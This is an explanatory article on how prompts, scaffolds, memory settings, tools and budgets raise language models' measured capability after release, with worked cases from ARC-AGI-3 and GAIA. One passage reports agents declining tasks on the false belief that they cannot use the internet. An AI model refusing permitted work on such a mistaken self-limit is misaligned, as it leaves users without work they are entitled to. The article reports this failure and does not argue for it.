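# How scaffolds, tools and prompts reveal latent capabilities of language models after release

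## What a capability score measures

A capability score records how well a language model did on a set of tasks, such as the share of questions it answered correctly or software bugs it fixed. Developers use these scores to compare models, and developers and governments use them to judge what harm a model could help someone do. A score depends on both the model and what the testers ran it with: the instructions, the software that managed its memory, the tools it could call and the amount of computation it could use. People usually quote it as a fact about the model alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public puzzle games with the benchmark's own software and 38.3% with two memory settings switched on. Anyone with access to a model can keep changing such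 things long after testing ends.

### One agent and one bug

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a one-line request to fix a login page that admits anyone who leaves the password field empty. The sample coding task in Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, is a bug of this kind. The agent then follows the loop that Bolin (2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

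A program around the model, called the scaffold (many sources say "harness"), combines the developer's request with other material to form the prompt, which is the whole text the model receives. In Codex, the prompt includes general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access, the current directory and, at the end, the request. Software then converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model produces its response one token at a time, using its weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed. The weights stay the same through everything that follows.

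The first response is probably a tool call, which is structured text requesting an action, in this case printing the file that handles logins. The model cannot open the file itself, so the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The second response might edit the file, and the third might run the program's tests. One test fails because the new code rejects an empty password but still accepts a missing one. After another edit and test run, the model produces an ordinary message reporting that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends.

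Each pass makes the prompt longer, and a long task can fill the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. When that happens, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a step called compaction, while other scaffolds drop the oldest messages. Tokens cost money, so testers usually set an inference budget, a limit on the computation the model may use for one task.

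Finally, a grader, usually a program, determines whether the attempt passed. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent finishes. For the login bug, the grader runs the tests on the program as the agent left it, regardless of what the agent says in its closing message.

The same weights could easily have failed with a different setup. Without a tool for running tests, the model would not have received the result showing that the login still accepted a missing password. A scaffold that drops old messages might have lost the login file before the second edit, and a limit of a few thousand tokens might have stopped the run after the first edit. The score would be zero in each case, so it would not show the cause of the failure. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives similar examples in its guidelines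 for testers, including a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the task instructions and an agent that submits its answer without checking it, even though plenty of its budget is left.

Fine-tuning differs from all of these changes because it alters the model's weights. It is further training, usually on far less data than the original run.

### The score as a function of three things

In this section, s(M, H, B) is the score that a model with weights M obtains with setup H (prompt, scaffold, tools and settings) and inference budget B. The score is averaged over repeated attempts because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Outputs still vary when the setting that controls randomness is zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of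 government-backed testing bodies.

The scoring rule also needs to be specified. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. It passes three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time, since 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. By the same arithmetic, it passes at least one of three about 98% of the time. One could honestly report any of these figures. For simplicity, s is always the plain average. If a procedure makes several attempts and submits the best, the selection step is part of H and the tokens for every attempt count towards B.

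The model M is mostly fixed, but its name on a leaderboard does not fully specify what was tested. Providers can offer the same model with different context lengths, or with its weights stored at lower numerical precision, and NAAIMES warns that the results can differ materially.

Papers often publish scores without H and B. Ghaderi (2026) reviewed well-known papers on agent benchmarks and recorded what each one disclosed about how its tests were run. The review was done because two papers often give different scores for the same model name on the same benchmark, and the reader cannot tell whether the difference comes from the scaffold, the sampling settings, the subset of tasks or the version of the grader.

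*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) describes the problem as a conflation of what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. The warning is useful, but there is no score s(M), independent of any setup, for a careful tester to find, as the warning may suggest. Even a model with no tools or memory has a prompt and a token limit, so its score still depends on a particular setup, and a tester can only compare setups.

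### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the best performance it can reach on a task. The techniques listed in AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's testing body, include prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and picking one, and having copies of a model criticise each other's work. The elicitation gap is what such effort could still add to a score. Let S be a stated set of setups and budgets, and let H₀ and B₀ be the ones the testers used. Then

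gap(S) = max over (H, B) in S of s(M, H, B) − s(M, H₀, B₀).

If S includes the tested combination, the gap cannot be negative. Adding more combinations to S can widen the gap but cannot narrow it.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on S. Suppose one model attempts 100 coding tasks, and these are the percentages it solves:

| Setup | 50,000 tokens per task | 500,000 tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
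| H₁: a single prompt, no tools | 22 | 23 |
| H₂: command line, oldest messages dropped | 40 | 46 |
| H₃: command line, old messages summarised, reminder to run the tests | 48 | 67 |

The testers used H₂ with 50,000 tokens and reported 40. For a user who can choose any of these setups, the gap is 8 points with a limit of 50,000 tokens and 27 points with a limit of 500,000. The model therefore has a latent ability to solve 60% of the tasks under the higher limit but not under the lower one, even though the weights are identical. "Latent" describes a relation between the weights and a set of conditions, so a claim that a model has a latent ability is not definitely true or false unless it specifies those conditions.

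If S is unlimited, it includes setups that supply the answers. Suppose the prompt in a setup H₄ contains finished solutions to all 100 tasks. The model copies them out and scores 100, so the gap becomes 60 points, but that doesn't show the model already had the ability. The formula doesn't exclude H₄, so whoever states S has to draw a line between a reminder to run the tests and an answer key. Some cases in between are hard to classify, such as a worked example of a similar bug, or a tool that a specialist spent a month building for this kind of problem. S also has to limit the budget. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts, so with enough tokens and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, even a weak agent is almost certain to succeed. If S allows light fine-tuning, the maximum also covers versions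 of the model with altered weights, so S has to limit the training too.

A model's capability score depends on the prompts used to test it. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models on several paraphrases of each question. It defined "Latent Maximum Capability" as the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one paraphrase, and "Reliable Capability" as the share it answers correctly in all of them. Both measures cover only the paraphrases tested. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the paper found a substantial gap between Latent Maximum Capability and accuracy on the original wording.

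The measure gives higher figures than the elicitation gap, however, because it uses the best wording for each question separately. If one wording gets only the first of two questions right and another gets only the second, the best single setup scores 50%, while the at-least-once measure gives 100%. A user who does not already know the answers cannot tell which wording will work for each question. Luck also inflates the figure. A model that guessed independently at random on ten paraphrases of a four-option question would be right at least once about 94% of the time.

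If testers try fifty prompts on the same tasks and report the highest score, that score is partly due to chance and may also reflect a prompt that suits those particular tasks. NAAIMES therefore advises tuning on one portion of the tasks, typically 70–80%, and taking the final score from the rest. It lists failing to separate them among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Even with separate tasks, a search covers only the setups that somebody thought to try, so apart from sampling error, its best score is a lower bound on the maximum over S.

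### Choosing the set

The guides disagree about what S should contain, mainly because their scores serve different purposes. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds on public leaderboard data, offer the simplest rule. They recommend fixing the scaffold to the one people will actually use when measuring a model's typical performance, and running several scaffolds and taking the best score when measuring its maximum. NAAIMES likewise says that elicitation need not aim for an upper bound, only for the level relevant to the testers' question.

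When an evaluation is meant to measure danger, the set S has to depend on who might cause the harm. Potential attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, as the AI Security Institute points out, so each kind of attacker has a different S. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected context of use. These two standards can require different elicitation. For example, a model may be expected to serve ordinary customers through a standard product but be misused by a skilled programmer with a month to spare.

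METR's guidelines are meant to estimate the performance that "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement" would make accessible, without requiring testers to do all of that enhancement. Testers sort failures by how they could be fixed. "Spurious" failures could be removed by a small amount of training, a better scaffold or a bug fix, and the same fix would work on nearly any task. Testers may patch these by hand, or even count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Testers try to reduce them on practice tasks, then count any that remain as failures. A middle group consists of failures whose fixes help on some tasks and hurt on others. These categories let a reviewer check against transcripts which improvements were assumed to be plausible. However, testers may sort a failure wrongly, because one that looks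 real today may have an easy fix that nobody has found. METR offered the recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not tested whether failures divide up in this way.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability more strictly, as an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve. Under this definition, a test result is a claim about scores nobody has seen yet. Test runs alone cannot establish this claim, because each run shows only that a score is reachable. The tester also needs an argument that the people who later use the model will not do much better.

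### What the agent takes to be possible

An agent acts on its understanding of its own situation, which can be wrong even when the testers' understanding is right. METR's list of failures includes agents that have internet access but decline a task on the ground that language models cannot use the internet, agents that try to use tools they were not given, and agents that ignore a browsing tool and fetch web pages through the command line. METR classes all of these failures as spurious, which is reasonable when estimating a score, but they may matter more when predicting what an agent will choose to do. They are still weak evidence of how the agent understands its situation, because a sentence such as "I can't use the internet" may be a habit left over from training.

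An agent's picture of its options comes partly from its weights and partly from its prompt. Bolin explains that the Codex agent gets information about its permissions from a note the scaffold puts in the prompt, and that the scaffold adds a new note if the permissions change mid-conversation. If a different scaffold widened the permissions without adding a note, the agent could write to more folders, but its plans might still rest on the old list. The example shows that the difference between the options an agent represents and those it actually has, which has its own theory, is distinct from the elicitation gap.

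Testers can misjudge what an agent can do without the agent making the same mistake, and vice versa. If testers give an agent too few tokens, their score will not show what it could do with a larger budget, but the agent may have judged its own chances accurately. If the agent wrongly believes that it has no network access, testers who know about the error can correct for it and publish an accurate estimate, while the agent keeps planning around a limit that does not exist. A large jump in score under a new scaffold is therefore evidence that the earlier test underestimated the agent. Determining whether the agent also underestimated itself requires separate evidence about what it expected.

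Both kinds of error matter more when the conditions change. For example, testers might examine a model with H₂ and 50,000 tokens, and a year later a customer might run the same weights with H₃, 500,000 tokens and a tool that did not exist at the time of the test. It is then unclear what the test missed, and whether the testers, the agent or both missed it.

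## One unchanged model with different prompts, memory and tools

In 2022 researchers at Google more than tripled a language model's score on arithmetic word problems by rewriting the examples in its prompt. Prompts usually contained a few example questions with their answers, followed by a new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate steps before each example answer, written in ordinary sentences. With eight examples that gave only the answers, Google's PaLM model solved 17.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. With eight examples that included the steps, it wrote out its own steps before answering and solved 56.9%.

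The technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, works because a model computes each new token from all the text before it. A model that has to answer at once must do the whole calculation within a token or two. If it first writes that twelve boxes of six pencils make 72, the 72 becomes part of its input for the next step. Wei and colleagues also tested two rival explanations. When the model printed a row of dots before the answer, it had extra tokens but no steps, and its score stayed close to the baseline. The score also stayed close to the baseline when the model wrote the steps after the answer. Models with fewer than roughly 100 billion weights wrote fluent but illogical steps and gained little or nothing.

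In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 no worked examples and only added the sentence "Let's think step by step". Its score on the same problem set rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Because the prompt contained no examples that could have taught the model a method, most of the method must already have been in the weights. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 since 2020, well before anyone published this gain, but the experiment used a newer version that OpenAI had trained further.

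Developers later trained models to reason step by step. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how outside researchers first applied the technique to existing models, after which OpenAI built an internal version and then sold it as a model called o1. Reasoning models like o1 write a chain of thought before each reply whether or not the prompt asks for one, so the 2022 instruction adds little. Providers usually hide this text from users. On a task with many steps, the scaffold determines whether the model receives its earlier reasoning on the next call.

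### The games and the score

Some of the clearest measurements of that choice come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game changes only when the player acts. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games such as g50t, in which "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. The player has to plan that path so that the ghost will hold a switch open. Games have at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. At least two members of the public, usually out of about ten who tried, completed each game.

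Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which providers see only when their models play them, and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition.

The score rewards economy of moves. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the agent needs a moves, the level score is

min((h/a)², 1.15).

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Unfinished levels score zero, and a cap prevents quick play on early levels from making up for them. The baseline is the median human player's move count. ARC Prize previously used the second-best player's, but luck affected it too much, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

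In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. An agent that completes only the first three levels scores 6/21, or about 29%, at the baseline pace, and about 7% if it takes twice as many moves. A large change in the score can therefore come from a smaller change in play. Only moves in the game are counted, not reasoning or tool calls.

ARC Prize's own scaffold gave models a short prompt and no tools, and returned each visible reply to the model on the next turn. With this scaffold, the best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private set.

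### Lost reasoning and lost history

By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private set and 13.3% on the public one. These scores were oddly low for a model that had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

ARC Prize had already studied why earlier models failed. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote a winning strategy for every public game and had coding agents compare it with the reasoning in the models' logs. This kind of comparison can show where a model went wrong, but if all the logs come from one scaffold, it can't show whether the cause was a weak model or a poor setup. OpenAI followed up by reading some of Sol's attempts and found that two features of the scaffold accounted for much of the confusion.

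The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Suppose on move 12 a model works out, over several pages of reasoning, that touching a yellow tile rotates its block. It then replies with a key press and a brief note. On move 13 it receives the record of past moves, the notes and the new grid, but none of its earlier reasoning. Unless the note stated the rule, the model has to infer it again and may reach a different conclusion.

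The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the window holds at most about 42 grids, which cover fewer moves when a move triggers an animation of several frames. People need about 50 moves for the sixth level of the game vc33, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching its end, along with everything it had observed on earlier levels.

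OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, retained reasoning and compaction. With retained reasoning, the scaffold sends an identifier for the previous response, which gives the model access to its earlier reasoning. Compaction replaced dropping the oldest messages. Sol then spent less time thinking before each move, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and it followed more coherent strategies. Its public-set score nearly tripled, to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

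The score squares efficiency, so making about 41% fewer moves would raise it by this much even if Sol completed no new levels. Sol did complete new levels in at least one game, where it solved all six and no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The comparison changed both settings together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Both changes mostly removed a handicap imposed by the official scaffold. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, but the scaffold did neither. METR would probably class the resulting failures as spurious, because the same fix should help on nearly any long task. ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings, so OpenAI's customers had this gain before the benchmark score reflected it.

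### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard scaffold, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, with a "provider adapter" that preserves private reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran each at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before replying. These are the scores on the semi-private games and the costs of the runs, to the nearest hundred dollars:

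| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

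The adapter raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by about 80 at low effort. Runs with the adapter cost less in every comparison, so a larger budget cannot explain the gain. On the games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard scaffold and almost none with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, so the games may not require much thought per move, although the standard scaffold's results alone might suggest that they do. The 96.7% score also makes it doubtful that retained reasoning was the whole cause of the improvement. If the setting really switches private reasoning off, there was little to retain, and the 61-point gain must have come largely from how the adapter kept the history.

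Costs mostly fell as reasoning effort rose, probably because an agent that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, and each move requires another call with a long prompt. The drop from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% with low effort is harder to explain. According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, each published score comes from a single run, so a difference of a point or two, such as the one between 98.6% and 99.9%, may be chance. The gap between the columns is far too large and consistent to be chance.

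Astra partly made up for the standard scaffold's poor memory by writing very dense notes. In one game, it wrote its plan for several moving parts as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the number after each verb stood for a colour. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Newer models have the same kind of gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with an adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard scaffold and 97.5% with a different adapter. Since the gap also appears with another developer's model and another adapter, it is less likely to be specific to OpenAI's models.

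### Agents that write a program for each game

Neither of ARC Prize's scaffolds normally lets a model run code. A coding agent can play the same games by writing programs. It can write a parser that turns the 4,096 characters of a grid into a list of objects and their positions. It can then write a simulator that predicts the next grid for any move, and check the predictions against the results of moves it has already made. Once the simulator is accurate, a search program can try thousands of sequences of moves in it and return a short one that wins.

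Trying sequences in a simulator suits the scoring rule very well, because the score counts moves in the real game but ignores computation. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats results with code execution as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced a scaffold called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema requires the model to decide what the objects in a game are, write the rule for how they change as a program, test the program against the recorded history and use it to plan. It reached 95.35% on the public set with GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.98% with a pair of Anthropic models. If a game scored below 80 with Sol at its extra-high setting, Zeng and colleagues reran it at maximum effort and kept the better score. For the 98.98%, they ran Claude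 Opus 4.8 first and gave the weak games to Claude Fable 5, so that figure does not describe a single model.

PRO-LONG gives the agent far less instruction, with a prompt of about 30 lines. After each move, its software adds the move, the agent's plan and the resulting grid to a text log, which the agent can search with code. Fox and colleagues compared this scaffold with the same coding agent without the log, using the same models, games and limit of 500 moves. The log added 15.7 to 21.0 points for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Both agents could run code, so the difference measures the effect of the log alone.

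They also varied the tools. These are GPT-5.5's scores on the public games:

| What the agent had | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, with file reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, with reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, with reading, search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log, with all tools, including file writing and editing | 41.2% |

The agent did no better with a read-only log than with code and no log. Giving it Python once it had the log made the largest single difference, adding 11 points. The last step raised the score from 38.3% to 41.2%, a gain smaller than the uncertainty of about 3.5 points on the final score.

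The agent without a log tried to use files as its memory. It spent 59% of its tool calls finding, organising and writing files, compared with 19% for the agent with the log. When Fox and colleagues erased both agents' working files after each call, the agent without a log lost about four points and the other lost almost nothing.

The log helped most in games where a player cannot work out the rules from the current grid. In the game m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. With the log, GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator without being told to, searched for routes of more than 50 moves and scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. In sb26 and cd82, where a player can see most of what matters on the board, both agents did well.

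ARC Prize saw similar behaviour when it ran GPT-6 Astra with PRO-LONG. For the maze game tu93, Astra began with a program for finding paths, then added one for combat and another for moving guards. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

Access to code and memory does not guarantee a high score. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent scaffold, to the ARC-AGI games and gave it both. It scored 5.2% on the public set at a cost of $2,912, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. DreamTeam, a scaffold with six specialised roles and a shared simulator, scored 38.1% that month at a cost of $18,000. In July, Retrodict, a scaffold that makes the agent test its rules against recorded history before it moves, scored 99.9% for $654. Entries on the leaderboard can use different models, so the rise from May to July reflects both better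 scaffolds and better models.

An agent can also reach a very high score without writing a simulator. NVIDIA's AVO, an agent for long tasks, relied on persistent memory, supervision and direct interaction with the games instead of explicit simulators. With Claude Opus 5, it cleared every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

### Which comparisons are like for like

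Headline jumps from about 30% to 99% usually have Claude Opus 5 at one end.

 

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by the team behind Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source toolkit for building agents, compares that score with the model's 30.16% on ARC Prize's official leaderboard. The 99.95% comes from the 25 public games, while the 30.16%, recorded in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), comes from the semi-private set. The two runs therefore differ in their games as well as their scaffolds.

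There is no simple way to convert scores between the public and semi-private sets. The April 2026 paper calls the public games materially easier, and early results fit that. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public set and 1.4% on the semi-private one, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%. The later testing policy, however, describes the public set as harder. Under that policy, the two scores should be within 15 points of each other. If that held for Opus 5, its public score with the standard scaffold would be at most about 45%, and the Strands scaffold would still have added at least about 55 points. The scaffold did improve the score, but the 70-point difference doesn't measure the improvement because it compares scores from different sets.

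People can also tune a scaffold to public games. ARC Prize demonstrated the extreme case with software that replays human solutions and can score 100% on the public set. Bedi (2026) reports a subtler case, in which Google's gemini-3.7-flash scored 96.42% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. A manual that gives away a game's rules is closer to an answer key than to a better memory, so this score is weak evidence of what the smaller model could have discovered alone.

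The table sets out the main comparisons, with the date of the higher score.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Same games? | Date of the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3%, standard | 38.3%, retained reasoning and compaction | Yes, public | July 2026, the month of its official score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3%, standard | 95.35%, Schema | Yes, public, with weak games rerun | July 2026 |
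| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, standard | 99.9%, provider adapter | Yes, semi-private | Launch day |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0%, coding agent without a log | 41.2%, PRO-LONG | Yes, public | July 2026, within about four months of release |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2%, standard | 99.95%, Strands | No | September 2026 or later; official score in July |

Astra's gain was already present at launch, and the opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score. The Opus 5 result came at least several weeks after the model's official score, but the idea behind it predated the model. Strands built its scaffold on PRO-LONG, and the same four researchers had submitted an earlier agent to ARC Prize's community leaderboard in March, four months before Opus 5 appeared. That agent used code to search game logs, so testers could have tried the method on Opus 5 in July.

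Comparisons between models can also mislead when the test conditions differ. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it did too. Both scores are semi-private, but Astra had the adapter and Sol did not. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Some press reports also presented OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol as a win over Opus 5's 30.2%, although the two scores came from different games and different scaffolds.

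### The dispute over the fair scaffold

ARC Prize wants to measure how close models are to general intelligence, which it defines as learning any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person does. If a scaffold were full of hand-written strategies, the score would partly reflect its designer's intelligence. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general system should not need such help, since its human testers were given no instructions or tools. Using the same minimal scaffold for every model also makes it simple to compare providers.

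ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87. On bp35, it scored 0% both with and without the scaffold. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the two results fit better with gains that carry over to some unfamiliar games than with gains that carry over to none.

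OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings people use. It says its models are trained with their reasoning retained and customers run them that way, so a test with a generic scaffold that drops the reasoning measures a product OpenAI doesn't offer. It adds that it had seen this happen on another public benchmark. OpenAI benefits from the settings it recommends, but Astra's results on the semi-private games support its main point. The adapter's features were not made for ARC-AGI-3, any developer can use them, and they added more than 35 points at every level of effort.

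A shared scaffold can also favor some models over others. If one developer trains its models to keep visible notes and another trains its models to rely on hidden reasoning, the same interface helps the first developer's models and hurts the second's. The choice of scaffold can change which model scores higher. In Faisal's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard scaffold, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with its adapter.

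In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejected scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, even if they differ between providers, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now publishes scores for both of its scaffolds under separate labels.

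Some scaffolds don't fall clearly on either side of Chollet's line. The Strands toolkit is a general product, but the code its team published for these games stores each grid in a log and prompts for moves in the benchmark's format. Code execution is also a general tool, and Codex users routinely have it, but ARC Prize leaves it off by default even with the provider adapter. If we accept OpenAI's argument from production settings, code execution should be turned on. Testing with it on would better predict what customers can do with a model. ARC Prize's standard scaffold is better for finding out whether a model can select on its own which information is worth keeping.

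ARC Prize expects the most general scaffold ideas to be built into the models eventually, as chain-of-thought prompting was. Retained reasoning and compaction have already moved into the providers' interfaces. OpenAI's models have also come to perform much better without these features. On the standard scaffold, their best semi-private score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% by the end of the year.

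## How far scaffold gains carry over to other tasks and models

ARC-AGI-3 suits scaffolds unusually well, because a player has to remember many moves and can save moves by simulating them. On other tasks, the effect of changing the scaffold ranges from nothing measurable to 44 percentage points for a single model. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) takes the 44-point figure from a comparison of six open-source scaffolds on 100 software bugs. Some scaffolds lower the score. To test whether better scaffolds raise capability in general, researchers have to hold the model and tasks fixed while changing the scaffold, then try the scaffold on tasks its designers had not seen.

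### The main designs

The simplest agent scaffold is a loop, often called ReAct, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. The Codex loop that fixed the login bug works this way. The loop lets the model correct mistakes using evidence from the task, but the model may start editing before it understands the problem, or use most of its budget on a poor approach.

In the version of the planner-then-executor scaffold that Starace tested, the model first writes a plan without access to tools. The same model then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools. The plan can keep a long task on course, but it may rest on a wrong guess about a file the model has not opened.

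Other scaffolds generate several possible actions and choose among them. Before each action, METR's Triframe scaffold calls the model once for strategic advice, several times in parallel to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then executes only the highest-rated action. This is meant to prevent occasional bad steps, which add up over a long task. An agent that chooses well 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of getting through 20 steps without a bad one. With three independent proposals per step and a perfect rater, the chance would be 98%. Real gains are smaller because the same model usually proposes and rates the actions, so it may repeat its own mistakes.

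Reviewing its own steps can lower a weak model's score. *Harness-Zero* (2026) had models review and replace steps in their own runs, and compared this with a scaffold made of ordinary code. Self-review raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 1 point and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4, but lowered the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest of the four models, by 12. Qwen replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed.

### Three designs on the same questions

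Starace compared three designs on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The designs were the plain loop, planner-then-executor, and Planner-Actor-Rater. In the last, a planner divides up the task, an actor does each part and a rater can ask for revisions. Five models attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), three times each. Starace registered the predictions before collecting the data.

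Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest effect, answering 56% of Level 2 questions correctly with the plain loop and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. This 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by an error in the connection to Anthropic's service. If those attempts count as failures, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds is 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Excluding the affected attempts, this held for the Anthropic models on Level 1, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the scaffold. Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat the plain loop on Level 2 for all three Anthropic models, but not for GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1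 Pro.

No scaffold was best for every model. The planner-then-executor scaffold gave Gemini its highest Level 2 score, 86%, at the lowest cost per correct answer of any combination. With the same scaffold, Haiku scored 22.6% on Level 1, about 23 points below its best.

The plain loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor, so some of Opus's 28 points may come from the tools. The two scaffolds with identical tools helped Opus by similar amounts, which fits that explanation, but GPT-5.5 had the same change of tools and gained little. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a planning step may help a model less if it already reasons before it acts.

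### Leaderboard data and the choice of baseline

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several agent benchmarks, usually with both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the strongest cases, models using the specialised scaffold could reach the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so this saving would equal roughly two years of progress. The specialised scaffold made models consistently cheaper and more accurate on ScienceAgentBench, but on GAIA, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others.

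They also used a regression to test whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores. Cost and choice of benchmark alone explained about half of the variation (adjusted R² = 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold raised the adjusted R² more than adding that of the model.

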